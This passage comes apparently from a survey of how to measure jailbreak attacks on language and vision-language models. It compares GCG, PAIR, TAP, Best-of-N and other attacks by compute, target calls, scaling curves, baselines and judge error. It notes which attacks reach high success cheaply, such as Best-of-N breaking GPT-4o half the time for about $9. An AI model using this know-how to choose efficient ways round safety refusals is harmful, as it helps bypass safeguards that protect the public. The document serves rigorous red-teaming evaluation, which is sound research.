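Ehghaghi and colleagues plot success against compute in a risk-compute curve, with one point for each of several step limits, up to ten steps. The vertical axis shows the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within the limit. The horizontal axis shows the average compute spent per request, and a request adds no more compute once the attack succeeds on it.

Suppose each step of an attack uses 10 TFLOPs, and the attack succeeds on two of four requests at the first step, on a third request at the third step, and never on the fourth request. With a limit of one step, the attack uses an average of 10 TFLOPs per request and its success rate is 50%. With a limit of three steps, it uses 10, 10, 30 and 30 TFLOPs on the four requests, so the average is 20 TFLOPs and the success rate is 75%.

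Two numbers summarise the curve. Compute to 50% risk is the average compute used at the smallest step limit where the attack succeeds on at least half of the requests. It is 10 TFLOPs in the example, and infinite if the attack never reaches that rate. Average efficiency is meant to measure how much success an attacker gains per unit of compute. The paper defines it as the area under the curve divided by the largest average compute. That formula gives an average success rate, which has no unit, but the published values are in risk per TFLOP, so they were presumably divided by compute a second time.

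These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 200 HarmBench requests:

| Attack | ASR after 10 steps | Compute to 50% risk (TFLOPs) | Average efficiency (thousandths of risk per TFLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 97% | 38.9 | 13.6 |
| JailBroken | 94% | 22.8 | 23.0 |
| GCG | 73% | 399.7 | 1.3 |

PAIR has the highest ASR, by three points, but it needs 1.7 times as much compute as JailBroken to succeed on half of the requests. JailBroken needed the least compute to reach 50% ASR on all nine models tested with all three attacks, although PAIR had the higher final ASR on three of them. An attacker who wants many successes for little compute would choose JailBroken's templates, but PAIR might justify the extra compute for someone who wants an answer to nearly every request to Qwen2.5-7B.

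Ten steps is a very short run for GCG. Boreiko and colleagues allowed it 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, 200 times as many candidates in total. A longer run could raise the 73% but would not lower the 399.7, because GCG had already passed 50% within ten steps.

FLOPs are less suitable for comparing target models. GCG's compute to 50% risk rose 20-fold, from 20.0 TFLOPs on the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 399.7 TFLOPs on the one with 7 billion. Most of this rise would have occurred even if both models had needed the same number of steps, because each pass through the larger model takes about 14 times as much compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the larger model resists GCG better, but the fall in GCG's ASR from 99% to 73% is better evidence of resistance.

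### Counting target calls

Developers of closed models rarely publish their parameter counts, so outsiders cannot calculate the FLOPs of a response. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives every black-box attack the same number of target-model calls, B, and reports ASR@B, the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within B calls. Refusals, blocked responses and warm-up responses all count toward B, and a batch of ten responses counts as ten calls. The protocol, called Fair-ASR, records attacker-model calls separately.

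One study tested 11 attacks on five models. On Llama-3.1-8B with HarmBench requests, TAP, which has a second model explore several lines of rewriting, reached a 60.5% success rate after 5 calls. Best-of-N, which makes random changes to a request and tries again until one works, reached 43.5%. After 100 calls, Best-of-N was ahead, with 96.0% to TAP's 91.5%.

That final lead is only nine requests out of 200, and He and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences at a single budget. But the same reversal appears in the average over all five models on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests:

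| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Best-of-N | 9.2% | 27.2% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |

In the full ranking of eight attacks, PAIR is last at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. A paper comparing PAIR with Best-of-N would show PAIR slightly ahead if it used five calls and 24 points behind if it used 100.

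ReNeLLM, which also rewrites requests with a second model, leads at every budget, but much of its computation happens before it queries the target. To reach 60% on JailbreakBench with Llama-3.1-8B as the target, it needed one target call per request and an average of 17.5 attacker-model calls. PAIR needed up to 13 target calls but an average of only 7.1 attacker-model calls. To reach 90%, ReNeLLM needed up to 4 target calls and an average of 30.3 attacker-model calls, while Rainbow Teaming needed up to 82 target calls and an average of 20.0 attacker-model calls. These counts understate ReNeLLM's compute because they exclude the classifier that checks each rewrite before it goes to the target.

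He and colleagues therefore look for attacks that no rival beats on both resources, a set known as the Pareto frontier. PAIR and ReNeLLM are both on it at 60%, because each uses less of one resource and more of the other. Which is cheaper depends on how much a target call costs the attacker compared with an attacker-model call.

The ranking also depends on the target. In a separate test on GPT-5 with 20 calls and a different judge, TAP succeeded on 50% of requests and ReNeLLM on 31%.

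### How success grows with effort

Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, fitted curves to the relation between FLOPs and success for four types of text attack. The types were optimisation, prompting in which a model refines its own attempts, repeated sampling, and genetic algorithms. They used a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly at first and then levels off. A common way to write it is

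success = a × (1 − e^(−C/b)),

where C is the compute, a is the ceiling and b sets how fast the attack approaches it. With a ceiling of 80% and b = 100 TFLOPs, for example, success is about 51% at 100 TFLOPs and 76% at 300.

Two fitted numbers can therefore distinguish an attack whose success rate rises quickly at first from one that reaches a high final rate, which a single attack success rate (ASR) can't do. Wang and colleagues found that prompting attacks tended to use compute more efficiently than optimisation attacks. When they compared the two kinds of update from the same starting state, the prompting updates made more progress.

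Boreiko and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their strongest attack, the token-replacing PRS, also did best on FLOPs, probably in part because its FLOP count excludes the work of developing its ready-made template. The limit on the input also affects compute. In one example on Llama-2-7B, the compute for a PRS attack rose from about 100 to 6,000 TFLOPs when the attack had to stay below the perplexity threshold.

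Extending a fitted curve beyond the tested budgets is also risky. Suppose half of the requests succeed on 50% of tries and the other half on 1%. After 10 tries, the overall success rate is 55% and seems to have levelled off, because nearly all the easy requests have succeeded. After 100 tries, it is 82%. A saturating exponential fitted to the first 10 tries would put the ceiling much too low.

The shape of the curve may also differ between attacks. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that without an injected adversarial prompt, success grew slowly, as a polynomial in the number of samples, while with one it grew exponentially. Plotting the measured points avoids assuming a shape.

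### Choosing between FLOPs and calls

The argument for counting FLOPs is that they include the attacker's computation. Under Fair-ASR's rules, an attack that took 5,000 gradient steps on an image and then generated one response would count as one target call, the same as sending an unaltered picture. Target calls alone therefore can't be used to equalise effort between white-box image attacks.

A FLOP count, however, adds the compute used by the attacker's model to the compute used by the target, though an attacker can't exchange one for the other. Someone with a graphics card can run a small attacker model all night, but may lose access to a commercial chatbot after sending it too many harmful requests. He et al. cite rate limits, abuse detection and account suspensions as reasons to treat access to the target as the scarce resource.

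In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) took five text attacks that usually generate one response at the end and had them generate many, while keeping total FLOPs equal. This raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points and reduced the FLOPs needed for the same success rate by a factor of up to 100. GCG can generate many more responses with little reduction in its other computation, because at its default settings the final response takes less than 0.01% of its FLOPs.

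In the worked example above, skipping one GCG search step would free enough compute for 52 extra responses, or five if the attacker also has to judge them. That trade is well worthwhile for an attacker who runs the model on their own hardware. If each response has to come from a company's server, the 52 responses require 52 target calls, which a limit of 20 would rule out.

FLOPs also don't convert neatly into time or money, because the conversion factor can differ between parts of an attack. GCG can test its candidates in parallel, while a model has to write a response one token at a time. A company may also charge far more per FLOP for its model than an attacker pays to run an open one. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that rankings by FLOPs carry over to time and money once researchers multiply by a factor for the hardware or contract, but this assumes that the factor is the same throughout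 an attack. On a single graphics card, the GCG runs took about 3 to 10 hours for 200 requests, and the JailBroken and PAIR runs took half an hour to an hour.

The threat model can determine which unit to hold equal. For black-box attacks on a hosted model, calls to the target model are the better main budget, with calls to the attacker model reported alongside. For white-box attacks, the budget should be measured in FLOPs, including gradient passes and any judging that guides the search. A study that compares both kinds of attack should report both units, because attacks that match on one can differ greatly on the other.

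### One-off preparation and hidden costs

If a universal image costs F to prepare and v for each use, then over n requests

cost per request = F/n + v.

Suppose a universal image takes 5,000 steps to make, a per-request attack takes 100 steps each time, and every step uses the same amount of compute. For a single request, the universal image uses 50 times as much compute. The two use the same amount at 50 requests, and at 5,000 requests the universal image averages one step per request.

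n often has no natural value. Dividing F by the number of requests in a benchmark makes the same image appear to use twice as much compute per request on JailbreakBench, which has 100 requests, as on HarmBench, which has 200. Reporting F and v separately is better because readers can then calculate the compute for the number of requests they care about.

An attack can also reuse preparation done by another method. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* describes UMK, an attack that starts from an image made with Qi and colleagues' method. Making that image takes 5,000 iterations, and UMK then adds 2,000 of its own. Counting only the 2,000 would make UMK appear to need fewer iterations than the attack it depends on.

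Tuning also uses compute. For InstructBLIP, Kim and colleagues tested up to 5,000 optimisation steps and selected 4,000, which gave the highest ASR, 86.0%. An attacker who follows their advice runs 4,000 steps, but finding that number took at least 5,000.

Compute and query counts miss the most work when an attack uses ready-made templates. Boreiko and colleagues note that a look-up table of finished jailbreaks would register as a zero-FLOP attack, and that AutoDAN and PRS both rely on ready-made text that hides how much work they really took. Under Fair-ASR, CodeAttack, a set of eight handwritten templates, averaged 90.7% on HarmBench with at most eight target calls and no attacker-model calls. The protocol does not count the work of writing and selecting the templates, which He and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

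A comparison can reasonably leave out the work of preparing a template when it measures the compute and queries an attack takes today, since anyone can copy a published template. Boreiko and colleagues reply that developers are likely to train newer models to refuse such templates, so the saving may not last. The same reasoning applies to a published universal image, which anyone can download. A comparison should therefore count preparation for both the template and the image, or for neither.

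### Image tokens and encoder passes

All the studies of FLOPs and calls described above tested text attacks, and Ehghaghi and colleagues leave multimodal models to future work. Their accounting methods carry over to VLMs, but their rankings of attacks may not. At each step, GCG has to test many replacement tokens, whereas PGD can follow the gradient directly and needs only one forward and one backward pass per example.

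A VLM first runs the image through an encoder, a separate network that turns it into tokens for the language model. The 2 × N × L formula gives a rough estimate of the compute for both parts. Suppose a VLM has a 7-billion-parameter language model and a 0.3-billion-parameter encoder, and each processes the image as 576 tokens. The request and the wanted reply add 100 tokens of text.

| Part of one forward pass | Calculation | TFLOPs |
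|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 2 × 0.3 billion × 576 | 0.3 |
| Image tokens in the language model | 2 × 7 billion × 576 | 8.1 |
| Text tokens in the language model | 2 × 7 billion × 100 | 1.4 |

The forward pass takes 9.8 TFLOPs in total, mostly for the image tokens rather than the encoder. If the backward pass takes twice as much compute, one PGD step takes about 29 TFLOPs, compared with 183 for a GCG search step on a text model of the same size. The PGD figure may be lower, because the usual 2-to-1 ratio comes from training, where the backward pass also computes a gradient for every weight, while the attack needs gradients only for the image.

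A 5,000-step attack at roughly 29 TFLOPs per step uses about 147,000 TFLOPs. If every step averages the loss over eight requests, the attack uses eight times as much compute, so papers need to report the batch size as well as the number of steps. An attack optimised on several surrogates needs a pass through each one.

Images also increase the compute needed for each target call. In this example, the model uses 3.5 TFLOPs to write a 250-token reply and another 8.4 to read the image. If a researcher generates 20 responses to the same image, the model can store its work on the image and reuse it, which lowers the total from about 238 TFLOPs to 78. Beyer and colleagues account for this reuse, called caching, for text. Caching helps much less during optimisation, because the image changes at every step and the model has to process it again.

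A direct copy of the text method could easily miss these costs, because Ehghaghi and colleagues' formula for a target response counts only the tokens that the model writes. This makes little difference for a short text request, but for this VLM it would leave out about 70% of the cost of each response.

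## Simple baselines given the same effort

An attack can beat its rivals at equal effort and still do no better than asking the same question many times. A model's responses vary, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on a later try. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If an unaltered request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 tries and 98% after 392. An attack that uses 392 target calls therefore has to beat 392 repeats of the unaltered request. The judge's mistakes add up in the same way, so a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses would almost certainly flag at least one of 392 harmless responses.

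### Best of 392 against a single response

The number 392 comes from a published result that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined. The attack, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. Its developers tested it on Llama 2 13B Chat, generating eight responses under each of 49 settings for each request. A classifier picked the most promising of the 392 responses, and the attack succeeded if the judge accepted that one. The developers reported an ASR of 0.89 and compared it with 0.31 for GCG, which got a single response per request after 500 optimisation steps.

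For a closer match, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produces as it runs and counting a success on any of them. However, GCG had the larger compute budget, because one of its steps can use as much compute as generating dozens of responses. The original comparison therefore gave GCG fewer tries but more compute.

They also reran Generation Exploitation with 49 responses per setting. On the same model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 under almost every setting, but the rate for the best of 49 rose with temperature, so most of the attack's apparent strength came from repetition. A higher temperature can have this effect by spreading the chances of success more evenly across requests. Suppose a model answers one request 40% of the time and never answers another. If a higher temperature makes both chances 20%, the average for one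 response is unchanged, but the average success rate after ten tries rises from 50% to 89%.

Giving one method five tries and another only one can reverse their ranking. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* reports that on Claude Haiku 4.5, FigStep beat the paper's visual cipher by 33.0% to 15.1% with one try each, and by 45.9% to 40.9% with five. Giving the cipher five tries and FigStep one would have put the cipher ahead by about eight points.

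### Repeating the unmodified request

An earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreaks gave each one about 50 tries per request but tried the unmodified requests only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, that single try succeeded on 31% of the 160 requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues generated 50 responses to each unmodified request at a temperature of 2.0, the success rate was 83%. The best jailbreak had reached 88% in the earlier evaluation, and most of the others were below 60%.

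The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 could be larger or smaller than it looks. The requests were also easy. Many were not really harmful, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps.

Repetition did less well on 100 HarmBench requests. Beyer and colleagues found that sampling 50 responses to each unmodified request gave a success rate of 46% on Llama 3.1 8B, and 1,000 responses gave 65%. Raising the temperature much above 1.0 worsened the results because the replies became incoherent. GCG, using a loss designed for repeated sampling, reached 84% with 50 responses after 250 steps. Optimisation therefore clearly helped when the number of target calls was equal.

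Equal compute is a harder test. By their estimate, one GCG step uses about as much compute as 92 responses, so 250 steps use as much as 23,000 extra tries, far more than the 1,000 they tested. A shorter run gives a closer comparison. Five steps with the new loss, followed by 50 responses, reached a 64% success rate using the compute of about 510 responses, roughly half of what plain repetition needed to reach 65%. Five steps with GCG's usual loss gave 46%, the same as no optimisation.

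Of the five attacks studied, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved on their starting prompts. An attack's success may therefore come more from its starting template or number of tries than from its search, and a repetition baseline can show this.

### Best-of-N sampling

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, built an attack from repetition. Each try makes new random changes to the form of the request, such as the capitalisation of text, the font in an image or the speed of speech. The attack needs no gradients and no attacker model, learns nothing from earlier tries, and stops at the first success. These are its results on 159 HarmBench requests:

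| Model | Text, 10,000 tries | Image, 7,200 tries | Audio, 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | not available |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

Sending each text request once, unaltered, succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Running the attack with 100 tries per request on GPT-4o cost $9 and gave a 50% success rate.

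Best-of-N's random changes to the prompt raise its success rate beyond what repetition alone achieves. With 500 tries per method, its success rate on three text models was 3.5 to 22 times that of plain resampling. For audio, it was 3 times as high on GPT-4o and 4.75 times as high on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Best-of-N is therefore a harder baseline to beat than plain resampling, and at 100 calls it also overtook TAP in the Fair-ASR tests.

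The successful inputs that Best-of-N finds usually fail when they are tried again, though. When Hughes and colleagues generated 100 new responses to each successful input, only 30% of the responses were harmful for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. ASR@N does not record the advantage of an attack whose finished input works nine times in ten, so researchers should also report how often each successful input works again.

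To describe how success grows with N, they fitted a power law,

−ln(ASR) = a × N^(−b),

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the text ASR was 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. A line through those two points has b ≈ 0.28 and predicts 75% after 6,000 tries, close to the measured 74%.

They also fitted the law to the first 1,000 tries and used it to forecast the final success rates. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average and tended to be too low for the models that the attack broke most often.

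### Predicting many tries from a few

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar law from differences in how hard requests are to break. If each try at a request succeeds with probability θ, the request remains unbroken after N tries with probability (1 − θ)^N, which falls exponentially. The average over many requests falls more slowly, because the requests still unbroken after many tries are the hardest.

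Their method, SABER, assumes that the chances follow a Beta(α, β) distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1). Averaging (1 − θ)^N over this distribution gives

unbroken share = ∫ θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β+N−1) dθ / ∫ θ^(α−1) (1 − θ)^(β−1) dθ,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. These are standard integrals, and their ratio is

[Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)],

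where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large N, the second bracket is close to N^(−α), so

unbroken share ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

For example, if α = β = 1, every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The exact unbroken share is then 1/(N + 1), and the approximation gives 1/N.

The exponent depends only on α because the requests that survive N tries mostly have a success chance below about 1/N, and α determines how many requests are that hard. A small α means many nearly unbreakable requests and a slow rise in ASR. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its formula is clear.)

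To use SABER, researchers make n tries on each request, count the successes, and find the α and β that make those counts most likely. They then scale the unbroken share they measured:

unbroken share at N ≈ unbroken share at n × (n/N)^α.

If half of the requests are unbroken after 100 tries and α = 0.4, about 20% should remain unbroken after 1,000.

A simpler method would estimate each request's chance of success per try using only that request's results, but this treats a request with no successes as unbreakable. A request with a 0.5% chance per try has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 tries, yet it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000.

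Feng and colleagues tested both methods on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. Using 100 tries per request, SABER predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the simpler method. Its largest error was about six points. They also found that on GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes like those in Best-of-N had a lower success rate than ADV-LLM, a trained attack, after one try, but a higher one by the 15th. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had a success rate of 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

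Forecasts for larger numbers of tries are less certain. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) compared forecasts with results from 10,000 samples on harmful requests, mathematics and programming. Existing methods were very inaccurate for large numbers of tries. A Beta fit came closest when the researchers divided the samples unevenly between problems.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent is not constant. In tests on small open models, it rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 at several hundred. Biroli replaces the Beta distribution with one with fewer nearly unbreakable requests, so the unbroken share falls faster as N grows. Fitted to 100 randomly altered versions of each request, Biroli's curve predicted the unbroken share after 10,000 tries to within a factor of about 1.2. SABER's Beta curve was off by factors of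 about 1.7 and 1.9 on the two models tested. Biroli's fit is evidence about the shape of the curve, but it used 300 responses to each version, or 30,000 per request, so forecasting this way takes a lot of sampling.

Halder and colleagues argue that the exponential growth they found under strong attacks occurs because such attacks give even the safest requests some minimum chance of failure. Biroli's alternative explanation is that the curve for any finite set of requests must become exponential once only the hardest request is left. Until researchers settle this, a forecast over a tenfold range is useful for planning, but a published ranking should rest on baselines run for the full number of tries.

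### A baseline set for multimodal attacks

An image attack can succeed because the model would have complied anyway, because attaching any image makes it less likely to refuse, or because the attacker had many tries. Five baselines separate these causes from the effect of the optimised pixels.

| Baseline | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Request without an image | How often the model complies with the text alone |
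| Request with the clean image | The effect of attaching a picture |
| Random noise at the same ε | The effect of disturbing the pixels without optimising them |
| Repeated sampling at equal target calls | The effect of having more chances |
| Text attack at equal compute | Whether attacking through the image is worth the effort |

In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to requests for 17 open VLMs. They tested 22 settings in all, because some of the models have a reasoning mode that can be on or off. The white image clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 of the 22 settings, making it stricter in ten and looser in seven. One version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 61.8% of harmful requests without the image and 29.3% with it, while Gemma 3 12B went from 76.9% to 92.5%. Ordinary photographs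 had a similar effect in most settings, but filler text of the same length usually did not.

On that version of LLaVA, comparing an attack only with the text-only request could overstate the attack's effect by about 32 points, which a blank picture would have added anyway. On Gemma, the same comparison would understate the effect of the optimised pixels. The text-only score would still matter to a malicious user, who could leave the picture out. The clean image should be the one the attack starts from.

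The noise baseline should match the attack's ℓ2 distortion as well as its ε. One way is to shuffle the attack's changes among the pixels, which keeps the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 norms the same unless some values leave the valid range. If the attack image is the best of ten checkpoints on validation requests, the baseline should be the best of ten noise images, chosen in the same way. Noise can be a weak baseline, as it was in the *SpeechGuard* study, but a gap between attack and noise as large as the one found there is good evidence that the attack's success came from the optimisation.

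Repeated sampling should use the clean image and as many target calls as the attack. If a white-box attack generates only one response, this baseline gets only one try, so it should also be run with equal compute. In the earlier worked example, 5,000 PGD steps used about 147,000 TFLOPs. Divided over 200 requests, that is enough to generate about 200 responses per request, or about 20 if the attacker also runs a judge on each response. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 87% with 200 responses and 18% with 20, so researchers should state whether they counted the judge's compute.

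The text baseline should be the strongest text attack that works with the same access. If a per-request image attack used the full 147,000 TFLOPs on one request, GCG could run about 800 steps with the same compute. Researchers can also convert the image attack itself into text, as *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* does with the same number of tries. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the visual cipher succeeded on 40.9% of requests and its text version on 10.7%, so the image helped. For the paper's visual riddles, the text version did better on all five models that received both. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the success rates were 39.6% for the text version and 13.8% for the visual one.

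A matched pair like this measures what the image adds to one method, but another text attack may be stronger than both versions. If the attacker controls only the image, as with a picture planted on a website, the text baseline doesn't apply. A user who controls the whole input can use either text or images, and text may work better. After 7,200 tries on GPT-4o, Best-of-N succeeded on 87% of requests through text and 56% through images.

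## Keeping judges, prompts and tuning equal

Two equally strong attacks can get different scores if the judge makes different mistakes on their responses. Chouldechova and colleagues give the score to expect from an imperfect judge as

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge accepts. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts.

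In their example, two target systems both have α = 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The expected scores are still 0.46 and 0.60. The error rates that fit these numbers are

- first system: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46
- second system: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

The whole 14-point gap comes from the judge, which misses more successes on the first system and counts more failures as successes on the second. Judge errors can create a similar gap between two attacks on one model.

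If the judge had the same TPR and FPR on both attacks, the measured gap would be the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With the second system's error rates, a true lead of 20 points would shrink to 12 but not reverse. The judge's error rates therefore have to match across attacks, and using one judge for every attack doesn't guarantee that.

Judges often disagree about how often an attack succeeds. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues ran ten text attacks on 25 models for *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) and scored about 5.3 million responses with two common judges, HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT. The difference between the two judges' success rates varied by attack and reached 25 percentage points. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack on two Claude models whose success rates were 24% and 40% with a rule-based judge but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge, which reverses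 the order of the models.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used human labels to measure judge errors. Of 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, people agreed that only 1,437, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper prints 78%, apparently because it swapped two percentages.) The paper corrects ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR before this correction and the lowest after it.

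That correction removes false successes but doesn't restore the ones the judge missed, because ASR × precision equals TPR × α when there is a single response per request. In the example above, it gives 0.38 and 0.45, although both true rates are 0.5. The study couldn't estimate how many successes the judge missed because people labelled only flagged responses. For the same reason, its finding that four other judges did little better than chance applies only to these difficult, flagged cases, not to ordinary refusals.

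### Checking the judge at each ε

A strongly distorted image may make a model produce garbled or irrelevant text, which a judge may count as a successful jailbreak because it contains harmful-sounding words. The evidence for this so far comes from text attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one judge that accepted responses containing only an end-of-text marker, and they suspect that attacks using strings of nonsense characters cause more false positives.

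Suppose an image attack truly succeeds on 40% of requests at both 8/255 and 64/255, and the judge's TPR is 90% at both. If garbled replies raise the judge's FPR from 5% at 8/255 to 25% at 64/255, the measured ASR rises from 39% to 51%. The success-distortion curve therefore climbs even though the attack's true success rate is unchanged.

To detect this, researchers can draw a random sample of responses for each attack at each ε, including those the judge rejected. People then label them without knowing the attack, the budget or the judge's verdict. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses by hand for any new attack. That is enough to find a serious fault, but it gives only rough error rates. If people agree with 80 of 100 flagged responses, the judge's precision could be anywhere from 71% to 87%.

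The same labels can correct the score. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, adapts a method called prediction-powered inference to small evaluations. In its simplest form,

corrected ASR = judge's ASR on all responses + (human ASR − judge's ASR) on the labelled sample.

Suppose the judge's ASR is 51% over 200 responses. In a random sample of 50, the judge labels 26 as successful attacks and human raters label 20, so the correction is −12 points and the corrected ASR is 39%. Its interval has to include the uncertainty from using only 50 human labels.

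How much the judge adds depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. By Arawjo's formula, if ρ² is 0.4, the 50 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts are worth about as much as 71 human labels without the judge. Arawjo considers a judge with ρ² below 0.2 too poor to use.

A statistically significant gap between two models can lose its significance when human labels replace those of an automated judge. Beyer and colleagues re-examined a comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. With an automated judge, o1 responded safely to 87.5% of the requests and Claude to 78.9%. If the models were equally safe, chance would produce a gap that large about 0.4% of the time. With human labels, the rates were 92% and 90%, a gap that chance would produce about 38% of the time.

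### Matching requests and code

Attacks also need to be tested on the same requests, and those requests have to be harmful. Beyer and colleagues note that papers have tested attacks on only 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests, often without explaining how they chose them. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten "political activities" requests from a published test set and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high score on borderline or harmless requests doesn't show that an attack can overcome a refusal.

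Small differences in code can matter as much as the choice of attack. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable setups, its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and leaving out the system message reduced it to 47%. On Llama 2 7B, omitting the whitespace token that the model expects at the start of the target reply reduced the rate from 91% to 63%.

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit with 12 attacks, fixes this and several related errors. The corrections raised ASR by up to 28% (apparently percentage points) with the same model weights, requests and attack algorithm. The toolkit also rejects token sequences that no typed text could produce. Older filters let some of these through in 94% of 3,000 GCG runs, so those runs partly searched over inputs an attacker could not have sent to a hosted model.

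A new attack could appear to beat an existing attack by 20 points because its inventors ran faulty code for the existing one. Before comparing the two, they should check that they can reproduce the existing attack's published score on the model and requests originally used to test it.

### Giving each attack the same tuning

Inventors usually know which settings suit their own attack, but may run its rivals with default settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures of how much the settings matter. The variant sensitivity measure is

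(best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR,

taken over all the settings tested. It is 0 if every setting does equally well and close to 1 if only one works. Union coverage is the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds.

PAIR was tested on 100 HarmBench requests in nine settings, which combined three instruction templates for the attacker model with one, two or three rounds of rewriting.

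| Target | Best ASR | Mean ASR | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |

Much of this sensitivity reflects effort rather than tuning, since the mean includes runs that stopped after one or two rounds. With three rounds on Mistral-7B, the three templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. Their mean is 59%, which lowers the sensitivity to about 0.14. The choice of template still matters, because researchers testing a rival method who happened to pick the weakest template would report 53% for PAIR instead of 69%.

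Union coverage has a similar problem. Trying three templates gives the attacker three times as many attempts, and Maple and colleagues did not test how many requests the best template would cover if it ran three times. They also tested 36 settings of an attack that teaches the model a cipher. On Mistral-7B, the best setting reached 81%, the mean across settings was 15.9%, and union coverage was 100%. With 36 attempts per request, the judge's false positives also add up, as they do in repeated sampling.

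One objection is that the best ASR is the right number to report because attackers will use the best setting. Maple and colleagues agree that it should be reported, but alongside the other two measures. For ranking attacks, giving each one an equal search matters more. Researchers can try the same number of settings for every attack, with equal compute, and use validation requests to choose among them, as they would to choose a model checkpoint.

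### Intervals for small test sets

A success rate measured on 100 requests estimates the rate on all similar requests. The usual 95% interval, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for small samples. If an attack fails on all 40 requests, for example, the interval has zero width, as if the true rate were certainly 0%. In simulations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that these intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer.

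They and Arawjo both recommend the Wilson interval for a single success rate. For a measured rate p on n requests, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For zero successes out of 40, it runs from 0% to 8.8%. These are the intervals for two other rates:

| Requests | Measured ASR of 50% | Measured ASR of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 35% to 65% | 77% to 96% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% | 83% to 94% |
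| 200 | 43% to 57% | 85% to 93% |

### Comparing attacks on the same requests

Suppose attack A succeeds on 90 of 100 requests and attack B on 92 of the same 100. Their confidence intervals, 83% to 94% and 85% to 96%, largely overlap, but this doesn't settle whether the attacks differ, because some requests are easy for both and others are hard for both. A paired test removes this shared variation by counting only the requests where one attack succeeds and the other fails.

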